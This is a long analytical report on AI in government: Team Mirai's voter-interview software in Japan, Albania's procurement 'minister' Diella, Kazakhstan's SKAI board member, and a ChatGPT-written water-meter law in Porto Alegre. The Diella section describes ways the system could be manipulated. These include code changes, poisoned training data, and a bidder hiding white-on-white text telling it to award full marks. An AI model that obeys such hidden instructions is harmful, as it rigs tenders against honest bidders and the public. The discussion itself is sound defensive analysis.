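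Team Mirai says it will work with either side, case by case. It joined the Centrist Reform Alliance and the Communist Party in submitting a bill for a survey on a planned rise in what patients pay for expensive treatment, and the right-wing party Sanseito on a bill to ban political donations by companies (Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026)). In the summer of 2026 it joined an opposition boycott of the Diet. The opposition accused the coalition of forcing through debate on bills to cut the number of lawmakers and create a secondary capital (News On Japan's *Opposition Boycott Leaves Diet Committees Running on Empty*).

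Team Mirai then decided to vote for one of those two bills, the one for a secondary capital, after the coalition agreed to add a provision on information technology. Other opposition parties were against the bill. Team Mirai had made a similar bargain before voting for a supplementary budget in December 2025. One lawmaker from a rival opposition party told Jiji Press that Team Mirai had little experience and was "playing in the hands of the ruling coalition". A rival has reason to say so, and small parties often trade votes for clauses they care about. Still, politicians make these bargains with each other, and Jiji Press mentions no consultation of voters in its account of the deal.

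Less is known about how broad listening affects the party's votes than about how it affects the manifesto. People spent more time discussing the bill to shrink the Diet with the interviewer than they spent on a typical topic. Those interviews produced thirteen findings, but Schneier and Sanders do not trace any of Anno's votes to those findings. A voter can look up an accepted edit to the manifesto, but would find it much harder to show that an interview changed a vote in the Diet.

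The party's influence on how other politicians work may last longer. Its public funding rose from about $1 million a year to about $5 million after the February election, and it has used some of this money to hire engineers. Its Gikai ("assembly") app gives each bill a page with an AI-written summary and a chatbot that answers questions. Anno told Sanders and Schneier that the LDP had agreed to start using Gikai, along with Marumie, a tool for tracking political money. If that goes ahead, many people could get their first impression of a government bill from software that a small opposition party designed. Few LDP voters will inspect or change the code, although it is open and the LDP itself could do so.

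Anno also helped set up a cross-party study group on AI and democracy. In July 2026 the group published *立法府機能強化に向けた提言* (2026), a set of proposals for strengthening the legislature. It criticizes the Diet for still printing and handing out huge quantities of paper and for depending on telephones and fax machines to share information.

### The case for broad listening, and some doubts

Sanders and Schneier see Team Mirai as evidence that technology can strengthen democracy. They call the interviews "a deliberative reasoning process that scales" and stress that voters can find out whether the party took up their ideas. In most countries, someone who writes to a party about its manifesto gets a polite reply at best, so a public list of accepted and rejected amendments is an improvement. Waseda University's Democracy Creation Research Institute ranked the party's 2025 manifesto first among all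 Japanese parties on criteria including consistency, specificity and civic participation. But Sanders and Schneier rely heavily on interviews with Anno and on the party's own figures, and they had already featured him in a book on AI and democracy.

People choose whether to talk to the interviewer, so its users may differ from other voters. Party links on social media are most likely to reach people who already follow politics online. The users may also differ from the party's own supporters. Sanders and Schneier associate Team Mirai with young, urban voters, but exit polls reported by The Star show that it did particularly well among urban voters in their forties and fifties.

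Anno concedes this, and told Schneier and Sanders that he uses the tools to discover a wide range of views, not to count how many people hold each one. His answer is good but incomplete. One pregnant woman who cannot afford a vaccine is enough to bring the problem to a politician's attention, even if she is not typical, but someone has to raise it. If people in a nursing home never use the app, their complaints about the food will be missing from the range of views as well as from the count. Governments that use AI to sort responses to public consultations have the same difficulty.

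Staff also choose the topics, set up the interviewer, and can reject any suggestion without breaking a promise. This discretion protects the party from organised campaigns, which could flood a chatbot with thousands of near-identical demands. It also lets a politician point to 9,700 suggestions as a sign of openness while adopting only the ones he already agreed with. To judge whether that happened, someone would need to compare the accepted and rejected suggestions and see whether the reasons for those decisions were consistent.

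Anno clearly has formal authority over the manifesto, but the software may have some of the effective authority. Nobody can read 36,000 messages in a morning, which is the kind of overload Aghion and Tirole described. If the summary had left out the participant who wanted the Diet to prove it could reform, Anno would probably not have known. Publishing the sessions lets others catch such omissions if they read them.

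Anno may come to depend on the software more. After visiting Taiwan, his team concluded that people used Join, one of Tang's platforms, less after she left government and it lost engineering support. He now argues that such tools must be able to run automatically, without a charismatic leader or paid human facilitators. That would make them cheaper to maintain, but facilitators are among the people most likely to notice when a summary is wrong.

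### Comparing the two parties

Japanese voters have never had the chance to choose between an AI leader and an AI listener in a national election, so the two parties' results don't show which one voters prefer. Path to Rebirth lost its 52 races before Okumura announced the penguin, so the penguin cannot have caused the defeats. Both parties had human leaders when they stood for the upper house in July 2025.

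The parties also differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of AI. Team Mirai had a detailed programme, a distinctive position on taxes and a group of engineers who could build what they promised. Path to Rebirth had the better start in some respects, since its famous founder, Ishimaru, had won ten times as many votes as Anno in Tokyo, but he soon left.

Okumura promised to delegate decisions to an AI but, as far as anyone can tell, has delegated none. Team Mirai made no such promise, but its software has conducted thousands of interviews and written more than half of the amendments in one version of its manifesto. The edit history of that manifesto is therefore better evidence of AI's influence on Japanese politics in 2026 than Okumura's AI penguin is.

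Team Mirai's success also shows that a party can rely openly on AI and still gain votes, at least in Japan. Schneier and Sanders cite a Pew survey in which Americans were about twice as likely as Japanese people to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The electoral system also helped, since all eleven of the party's lower house seats came from proportional lists. Its 6.66% of the vote would not have won a seat in Brighton or Cheyenne, where only the first-place candidate wins.

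## Diella, Albania's AI minister for public procurement

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to give an AI system the title of minister. The prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that the system, Diella, would make all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that Diella has evaluated a bid or awarded a contract. In November the government was still preparing to build the procurement software that Diella would use.

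### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and use other public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the site, built the chatbot with Microsoft, using OpenAI's language models. A later version added a voice and an animated figure of a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

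On 11 September 2025, after winning an election in May, Rama presented his new cabinet to his Socialist Party and introduced Diella as its first virtual member. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he said tenders would become "100-percent corruption-free". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) describes former ministers in prison or on trial and a mayor of Tirana in jail on corruption charges. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly named corruption in procurement as a major obstacle.

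Other governments had already tried AI avatars. In March 2023 Romania introduced Ion, an "AI councilor" that would analyse and summarise what citizens wanted. Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Ion's live conversation with the prime minister was staged and that its website had stopped responding by early 2025. Diella's announced job was more consequential than Ion's because it included choosing who gets public money.

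On 18 September the government played a three-minute video of Diella on two large screens in parliament. The avatar said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. They believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, but Semini notes that they did not explain how.

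Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought the avatar had served Rama as "a second center of attention" because the opposition debated it instead of the government's programme. The opposition chose to protest, so Rama is not solely to blame for the lost debate. But the avatar's speech was a video, so members of parliament could not question it as they could a minister.

In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant AI assistants for members of parliament, connected to Diella. The Socialists hold 83 seats. AKSHI answers to the prime minister, so these members would get help from a system controlled by the government they are supposed to scrutinise.

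### The decree and the constitution

President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister by decree on 12 September 2025. Article 2 of the decree also gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", in the translation used by DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Press accounts differ on details such as the article's number, but they agree that Rama is responsible. The president's office said that the decree appointed only the prime minister and assigned him "a specific function" (Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*).

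When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he did not call Diella's role a ministerial post, CP24 (2025) reported. Three days later he approved a 16-member cabinet that did not include Diella. Diella therefore has no seat or vote in the cabinet, unlike SKAI, which has both on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund.

The main legal objection is that a minister must be a person. DW reads Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, "something no algorithm can be". He added that Albania's laws on data protection and the civil service do not settle who is liable for what an AI system does.

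The decree may survive this objection because it gave the prime minister another task rather than making Diella a minister, and governments routinely set up software projects. But that defence undercuts Rama's original promise. If Diella is only software that the prime minister oversees, it has no legal power to award contracts, and a human official would still have to do so.

Sali Berisha, who leads the opposition Democratic Party, said the party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court (Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*). As of December 2026, web searches turn up no ruling.

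One Facebook user predicted that the stealing would continue "but now the blame will go to Diella". The decree formally prevents this by making Rama responsible for the system. But accountability also requires an explanation. If Diella gave a road contract to the wrong company, Rama could explain the choice only if somebody had kept a record of how the software reached it.

### The investigation of AKSHI

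In December 2025, Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Tirana Times named AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi. The court also put three businessmen under house arrest.

The fullest account of the case comes from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises its findings. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders to favour a criminal group and of taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, and have also charged two technology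 company owners.

As of August 2026, these were still allegations. The investigation was open, and prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused. A court has ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash, but a seizure order during an investigation is not a finding of guilt. The suspect tenders do not include Diella's development, and there is no evidence in the case that anyone tampered with the chatbot or took a bribe to build it.

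The case still matters for Diella because the same agency, AKSHI, would probably have run the system if it had judged tenders. AKSHI also answers directly to Rama, according to Anliker, a reporter for the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. The politician responsible for Diella under the decree therefore also oversees the agency that maintains it, which leaves little independent control over either. This is not evidence that Rama knew of any rigging.

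### The actor's lawsuit

Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor, was watching the cabinet presentation at home when she saw that the new minister had her face and voice. According to her court filing, she had agreed in December 2024 to let e-Albania use them for its chatbot for one year. She says nobody told her that the chatbot would be made a minister.

Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and the private company that helped make the avatar. She wants €1 million in moral damages and has asked the court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules. The government replied that the claim "has no basis". The court scheduled a hearing on the suspension for 23 February 2026. IntelliNews mentioned the dispute in August but did not report an outcome.

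Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that a person's image and voice are personal data under Albanian law, and that any use beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. If Bisha has described the contract correctly, both limits are a problem for the government, because a chatbot that explains how to renew a document has a different purpose from a minister who defends the government in parliament, and the agreed year ended in December 2025.

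Strangers have addressed Bisha as "Minister Diella", and she said she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament. People thus associate her with political statements that she did not write and could not refuse to make, and the public does not know who wrote them.

### How a tender works, and where Diella would come in

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy ten ambulances. Officials first write a specification that describes the vehicles and the conditions bidders must meet, and they set a maximum price. Companies then submit bids. A committee evaluates the bids, the ministry awards the contract, and a losing company can appeal.

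Rama's promise in September 2025 covered every decision in this process. In a November 2026 speech, he set out a more specific plan, which the government published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. A central purchasing body would run tenders for ministries, with Diella involved at several steps.

| Step | What normally happens | Diella's role in the November 2026 plan |
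|---|---|---|
| Specification | Officials describe the purchase, set conditions for bidders and fix a maximum price | Oversee the technical specifications and the calculation of the maximum price |
| Bids | Companies submit their offers, with documents to prove they qualify | Supply each company's details from more than 40 public registers |
| Evaluation | A committee rejects bids that break the conditions and ranks the others | Oversee the examination and scoring of bids |
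| Award | The public body picks the winner and signs a contract | No final say, since decisions stay with people |
| Appeal | A losing bidder asks a review body to overturn the result | Only a general promise of algorithms for every stage |

The second row is probably the least controversial part. A small ambulance dealer would no longer have to collect certificates from several offices to show that it is registered and has paid its taxes, because the state already has that information. This would save the dealer time and give officials fewer chances to deliberately lose documents.

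The specification and the evaluation have much more influence on who wins. Rama did not define "oversight", which could mean anything from checking a form for missing fields to writing the specification and scoring the bids. In the second case, the official who signs the award would receive a nearly finished decision. A central body that handles tenders for many ministries will also be busy, and the overload described by Aghion and Tirole would give Diella more effective authority. The new plan is more modest than the old promise, but Diella could still in effect decide many tenders that a person signs.

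### What Diella was doing by late 2026

A month after the promotion, Diella was still answering simple questions on e-Albania. The IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". In February 2026 he told Shehu there was still no public evidence that it had become a decision-maker.

The government's timetable also suggests that AI was not yet in use in procurement. Around September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said she aimed to introduce it by the autumn of the following year (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). She was speaking at the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, the United Nations agency for project services, to give the central purchasing body six months of technical support. According to a headline of 7 October, ABC News Albania's *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*,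 she promised a start "within the autumn". The two dates conflict, but both put the start after she spoke. In November, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

According to the news site Charter 97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but ministers were still announcing the start of AI in procurement almost a year later. The experts may have been describing the plan, or crediting Diella with the work of existing software. The government's timetable is better evidence, because ministers would have had a strong reason to publicize any tender that Diella had already evaluated.

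By then, Rama had also changed how he described Diella. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had not created it to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He said that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). This is a claim about normative legitimacy, and Hazizaj had made much the same objection a year earlier. Rama's standard requires a named official to make each award, so he could not meet it and also keep his promise to entrust all tender decisions to Diella.

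Diella's clearest role in procurement so far has been publicity. In November it presented the central purchasing model in a video message (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, which is to join Diella in the new system (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

The chatbot has probably been of some use in ordinary services. By September 2025 it had helped people with about 1 million digital inquiries and documents, according to Semini. A mid-2025 count was much lower, at 36,000 documents, perhaps because it left out inquiries. Diella guided people to the right service, while the existing e-Albania software still produced the documents. That guidance can help someone who needs proof of residence for a school but doesn't know what the form is called. Neither figure shows how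 many people got what they needed or how long it would have taken them without the chatbot. In February 2026 Diella won an award for government innovation in Dubai, from a field of more than 1,500 entries, but the award is not evidence that it made tenders less corrupt.

### The argument that nobody can bribe an AI

Rama's case for Diella starts from a real problem, which is that human evaluators can have personal ties to bidders. In January 2026 he said it was "not easy to be totally fair and transparent in a country of cousins" (Koha). Albania has fewer than three million people, so an official who scores bids may well have gone to school with one of the bidders. Software has no relatives and can't be bribed or threatened. It can also apply the same criteria to every bid and record each score.

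But a company does not need to bribe the evaluator if it can bribe someone earlier in the process. In the ambulance tender, a dealer could pay an official to require a sliding door exactly 131 centimetres wide, which only that dealer's model has. The dealer would then win even if Diella scored every bid correctly. If Diella also wrote the specification, the dealer could pay whoever tells Diella what the ministry needs.

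Companies can also corrupt a tender after the evaluation. IntelliNews reports that, in the AKSHI case, prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025. They believe his captors threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If this is true, an honest evaluator would not have protected him, because the threats were aimed at a bidder.

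Other tenders attract only one bid, so there is nothing to rank. By Rama's figures, this was true of 23% of Albanian public contracts in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. AI could flag these cases and compare the price with what other public bodies paid. Someone would then have to find out why no other company bid, which could mean interviewing people who are afraid to talk.

The software itself could also be manipulated. Kayser-Bril warns that anyone with access to Diella's code could change it to favour certain bidders, or could plant misleading examples in its training data, and might leave no trace. He argues that a system nobody can audit would make collusion safer for officials, who now risk exposure whenever they fix a tender. A hidden change to Diella could affect every tender in the country, whereas a corrupt committee member can affect only those that come before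 one committee. Bidders might also try to manipulate the system, for example by using white text on a white page to hide an instruction to award full marks.

The AKSHI case makes this risk less hypothetical. If the prosecutors are right, people at the top of the agency that built Diella were already selling the outcomes of tenders. If Diella had been evaluating bids, they could have had access to both the scoring system and the records that might have exposed them. Even if a court clears all of them, it would be unwise to give one agency control over both the scoring and the records.

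The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. This could answer much of Kayser-Bril's objection if, for example, an independent auditor could rerun an old tender on the same version of the software, get the same scores and see who had changed the rules beforehand. In October 2025, DW found that the government had given no details of Diella's code, training data or human supervision. In August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

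More broadly, Rama argues that procurement is already in better shape than the scandals suggest. In his November speech, he compared them to a failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 successful ones a year do not. Tenders without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, he said, and small and medium-sized companies win 93% of contracts. SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the OECD that assesses public administration, gave Albanian procurement 81 points out of 100, the highest score in the region.

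He is right that one scandal is weak evidence about the average tender. But his percentages count procedures and contracts rather than money, so thousands of honest purchases of school desks could outweigh a few rigged server contracts worth millions. The fall in tenders without competition happened before Diella had any known part in procurement, so it is better evidence for the effect of the legal reforms that Rama also described in the speech.

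Albania's special prosecution unit, set up in 2019, is another conventional reform. EU officials wrote in November 2025 that it had "produced positive results in combating high-level corruption", but that corruption was still widespread in sensitive sectors. A month later, the unit's investigation led to the house arrests at AKSHI.

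## SKAI, an AI system with a seat on Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund board

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan made an AI system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), a member of the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund says that SKAI has voting rights. This is a larger formal role than Albania gave Diella, which received the title of minister but no seat or vote in the cabinet. As of December 2026, web searches turn up no document that defines SKAI's vote or shows how SKAI has used it.

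### What the fund owns and who runs it

Samruk-Kazyna is the holding company through which the Kazakh state owns many of the country's largest businesses. The government created it in 2008 by merging two older state companies, and still owns all of it. The fund has $96 billion in assets, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. It holds 87.42% of the oil and gas company KazMunayGas, 75% of the uranium producer Kazatomprom and all of the national railway, KTZ, according to the OECD's *How to apply effective governance to harness the benefits of A.I.*

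The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs the board. In mid-2026 its other members were the fund's chief executive, an assistant to the president, four independent directors and SKAI. The board approves the fund's budget and five-year plan, and decides when to issue bonds and buy or sell companies. It also monitors large projects, such as a gas network for the town of Kosshy. Households there may notice a delay to the network more than most new laws, but they don't elect the directors. The government appoints them and can dismiss them early.

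### How SKAI works, and its first meeting

SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) explains that SKAI analyses the board's decisions since 2008, along with regulations and other documents the fund has accumulated. The system runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company in the fund's portfolio.

The fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana on 2 October 2025. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". The human directors are all men, and SKAI appears on a screen at meetings as a young woman in a jacket with Kazakh patterns, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

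SKAI joined its first board meeting on 17 October (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025). According to the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from Kazakh producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75% on the same period of 2024. It also forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan for the year, partly because of a deal for locomotives. The account does not mention SKAI voting.

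A member of staff with a spreadsheet could have given the same report. Some of the figures also needed explaining. The money went to 497 producers, down from 516 the year before, so the fund was spending far more with slightly fewer companies. The account also lists 414 contracts for the 2024 period, which is probably an error, since that is fewer than the 516 producers and the 2025 figure is 7,227. It is unclear whether SKAI made the mistake or someone introduced it when writing up the meeting.

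### What kind of member SKAI is

Documents from the fund, Samruk-Kazyna, describe SKAI in several ways. The October 2025 announcement called it a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". *Board of Directors and its Committees*, in the 2025 annual report, lists it as a member from 26 September. *Board of Directors*, in the sustainability report for the same year, also counts SKAI among the eight members but not among the four independent ones. *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance*, in the annual report, mentions only that the board has been using "a system based on artificial intelligence technologies".

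A draft document for listing KTZ's shares in Hong Kong describes SKAI in more cautious terms than the announcement. Its section on the railway's owner, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed by the government to improve transparency and the quality of decisions. The section does not mention voting rights or whether SKAI counts towards a majority.

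Stock exchange notices show that SKAI counts towards the size of the board. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) reported six members after one left on 25 September, the day before SKAI joined. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) reported "eight people" in December, although only one person had joined in between. But a board can have members who attend and speak without voting, so the count does not show whether SKAI can vote.

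The human member who joined in December was Yerbolat Dossayev, then a deputy head of the presidential administration. The government elected him by decree No. 1118, which Samruk-Kazyna (2025) cites in its notice of the appointment. Web searches turn up no equivalent decree for SKAI. Such a decree, or the fund's charter, would be the natural place to define SKAI's powers.

Whether SKAI's vote is full or advisory could change the outcome of a close decision, because the board decides by simple majority. When SKAI joined, there were six human directors. If they had split three to three over the sale of a company, a full vote from SKAI would have broken the tie. If its vote was only advisory, the tie would have stood unless the chairman had a casting vote. With seven human directors, as in mid-2026, a full vote could turn a 4-3 decision into a tie.

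According to the available documents, SKAI is a formally appointed board member on a trial basis, and the fund says SKAI can vote. It is still unknown whether its vote has the same legal force as a human director's.

### Six meetings and no published votes

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its appointment and the end of 2025. It probably missed the one on 2 October, the day of the presentation in Astana and two weeks before SKAI's first meeting. According to KASE's *SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors decides to issue 10 common shares* (2025), the board decided on the share issue that day.

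The board met in person five times in 2025. Its other 16 meetings were "absentee" ones, in which directors vote without gathering, so at least one of SKAI's six meetings must have been absentee. A human director normally takes part in such a meeting by returning a ballot. Somebody may therefore have recorded a position for SKAI, but the annual report does not explain who did so or how they got it from the software.

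The annual report's account of the board's work and the stock exchange notices of its decisions don't give individual directors' votes. Web searches turn up no recorded vote by SKAI, no dissent and no decision that the board changed on its advice. This absence does not show whether SKAI has influence, because the public would see the same list of approved decisions if every director ignored SKAI and it always voted with them, or if SKAI sent a recommendation before each meeting and busy directors adopted it without reading the papers.

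The second possibility is plausible. The government says SKAI can produce a reasoned recommendation on every agenda item. Absentee voting, which gives directors less opportunity to question an analysis together, rose from four of ten meetings in 2019 to 16 of 21 in 2025. In Aghion and Tirole's model, effective authority would then shift towards SKAI because it has all the files. To measure SKAI's influence, the fund could publish its recommendation on each item, dated before the directors discussed it, next to their votes.

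### A director's duties, applied to software

Directors have power over other people's money, so company law normally subjects them to duties and penalties. Some of these can apply to SKAI with small changes, but others need a person.

#### Care

Directors owe a duty of care, which means they must inform themselves and use reasonable judgement. SKAI can do part of this better than people, since it can read a 600-page investment proposal before every vote. But a careful director also notices what is missing from the proposal and asks for it, or phones an engineer who might contradict the managers. SKAI relies on what the fund's staff give it, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it can demand documents or make such calls.

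A court can find a human director negligent by comparing their conduct with what a reasonable director would have done. It could test SKAI's output in a similar way, but it would have to find someone else negligent, such as the staff who left out a document or the directors who relied on the result. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report says that directors remain responsible for decisions even after a committee has studied the matter. The same rule would make sense for SKAI's advice, although the report does not apply it to SKAI.

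#### Conflicts of interest

The fund's directors must declare their conflicts of interest when they take office and regularly afterwards. A director with a conflict does not vote on the matter, and the minutes record this.

SKAI has no shares or relatives, but it depends on organisations that have interests. Kazakhtelecom, for example, owns the machine on which SKAI runs. If the board had to decide whether to sell Kazakhtelecom or give it money for more computers, a human director whose office and equipment came from the company would have to disclose this and might have to abstain. The fund could list subjects on which SKAI must not vote, starting with SKAI's suppliers, but web searches found no such list.

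Keeping SKAI independent of the state as a whole is harder. The government appointed it, a state-controlled group runs it, and the fund chose the documents it reads. The prime minister and the president's assistant are not independent either, but nobody claims they are. Four human directors, one of whom runs an energy company in the United Arab Emirates, are supposed to provide an outside view. They can resign over a decision and explain why in public, whereas SKAI cannot resign. Whoever controls its instructions could also make it stop objecting.

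#### Liability

SKAI cannot pay damages or go to prison. Suppose the board votes 5-3 to buy a failing mine, with SKAI in the majority, and a court later finds that the directors who approved the purchase were reckless. The four human directors in the majority could face claims, but nobody would be liable for SKAI's vote unless the government or the fund had agreed to accept liability.

The other directors might also defend themselves by citing SKAI's advice. Boards often commission an outside expert's report partly to show that they took care, and a recommendation from SKAI could serve the same purpose more cheaply and at any time. Whether a court should accept that defence would depend on whether the directors had checked the advice or had good reason to trust the system on that kind of question.

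#### Dismissal

Dismissal is the easiest of these to apply to SKAI. The government ended Dossayev's membership in March 2026, after he lost his job in the presidential administration, and it can remove SKAI in the same way. Directors also serve terms of up to three years, and their re-election depends on a satisfactory performance review.

An engineer could in effect replace SKAI without removing it from the board. A new version of the model, different instructions or new documents could change its advice between meetings, while the list of directors stayed the same. The government cannot replace a human director without telling the stock exchange. The fund could address this difference by requiring the board to approve each change to SKAI and keep the old version for comparison.

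The board's performance review would also need to change. In 2025 the directors assessed the board's work for the previous year with a questionnaire. SKAI could fill in the form, even favorably, but this would be a poor test of its judgment. A better test would be to give SKAI a few dozen old proposals whose results are now known, withhold the results, and see whether it identifies the bad ones.

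### The case for a director that remembers everything

The fund's best argument for SKAI is institutional memory. Samruk-Kazyna says in its sustainability report that analysing decisions since 2008 helps keep management decisions consistent over time. The board has a problem with turnover. Three presidential aides held seats at different times in 2025, and a fourth joined in April 2026. Luca Sutera, the longest-serving director at the end of 2025, had joined only in July 2020, so none of the human directors had served during the board's first eleven years.

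Reviewing past decisions is a lot of work, because the board considered 699 matters between 2019 and 2025 alone. If managers ask for money for a power station, a new director is unlikely to know that they asked for a similar sum six years earlier and missed every deadline. SKAI could find the earlier request in seconds. It could also show that the board had refused another company on the same grounds, which would make favouritism harder to hide.

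SKAI doesn't need a vote to do any of this, however. A good search tool would find the old power station just as well, and the directors could then judge its significance. A seat might still help if it guaranteed that SKAI's analysis reached every director as well as the managers. A public vote would also put its advice on record and oblige anyone who disagreed to give reasons, but the fund gets little of this benefit while the votes remain unpublished.

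Consistency with past decisions is valuable only if those decisions were good. On 1 December 2026 Tokayev said that people had come to associate the fund with excessive bureaucracy, inefficiency and corruption, and he criticised its boards of directors as ineffective. According to Kemelova, he said that 57% of the fund's purchases without competition are deals between companies in the group. He also saw a conflict of interest in the fund writing its own purchasing rules, making the purchases and checking that they comply. A system that relies on precedent would have many past examples to support another such deal. It might be more useful if the fund told it to flag repeated exceptions to open competition, but someone would have to decide that these were a problem.

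### Arrests at the fund, and its plans for more AI

In November 2026 the authorities detained Zhakupov and the head of KTZ on suspicion of corruption, and a court ordered both men held in custody. Vremya's *Будут под арестом* (2026) reported that investigators had not disclosed details of the case. The suspicions are unproven, and no public evidence connects them to SKAI.

SKAI had been on the board for more than a year by the time of the arrests. The arrests do not show that it failed, because the alleged offences may have happened before it joined or may never have come before the board. But the case illustrates a weakness in using SKAI to improve transparency. A chief executive's staff normally prepare much of what a board reads, so a system that works from those papers has trouble checking the people who wrote them.

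The fund's managers also planned to use AI far beyond the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Message from the Chairman of the Management Board* set a goal of involving AI in 70% of management decisions within two years. The goal does not define involvement, which could range from correcting the grammar in a memo to choosing a supplier. By its 2025 sustainability report, the fund had introduced more than 35 AI assistants for work such as procurement, law and investment, on a platform called SKAI Assistant.

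These assistants could have more authority in practice than SKAI itself. If an assistant drafts an investment proposal and SKAI then reviews it for the board, the two may share the same data and blind spots. If they agreed, SKAI's review would look like a second opinion but add little new information.

Zhenis Kassymbek, a former mayor of Astana, replaced Zhakupov on 1 December. Tokayev told the new management that AI must not become a "toy", according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. The article does not report him mentioning SKAI. Tokayev gave the government a month to draw up reforms of the fund and until 31 March 2027 to assess its managers' performance.

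## Laws drafted with AI in Porto Alegre and the United Arab Emirates

In 2023, ChatGPT wrote one of the laws of Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people. The councillor who had asked for the text did not tell his colleagues about ChatGPT's role until the law was in force. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a far larger plan, in which AI would track the effects of the country's laws and regularly suggest changes to them. As of November 2026, the government was still developing that system.

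### The water meter law

In June 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal law forbidding Porto Alegre's water department, DMAE, from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. His one-sentence prompt, which appears in English in South China Morning Post's *City officials in Brazil voted to pass bill that was secretly written*, specified that the bill should come from the legislature and not the executive. About 15 seconds later he had eight articles and a written justification.

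ChatGPT's draft added a good deal to the request. A document on the website of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, shows the draft and the council drafting staff's revision side by side. The mayor signed the revised version into law as Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023).

| Subject | In the prompt? | ChatGPT's draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
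| Charge for a stolen meter | Yes | DMAE may not charge the property owner | DMAE may not charge the user of the service |
| Reporting the theft | No | Owner must tell DMAE immediately | Same, for the user |
| Deadline for a new meter | No | 30 days | 30 days |
| Missed deadline | No | No water bills while the meter is missing | No charge for the period without metering |
| Negligence | No | DMAE may charge an owner who failed to secure the meter | Same, for the user |
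| Further rules by DMAE | No | Allowed | Removed |

Rosário, the bill's sponsor, could not have explained why the chatbot's deadline was 30 days rather than ten or sixty, though 30 may be sensible. "Who knows where she got the 30-day thing from!" he said of the chatbot in To Vima's *The City That’s Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. He said he had asked DMAE for help and got no reply.

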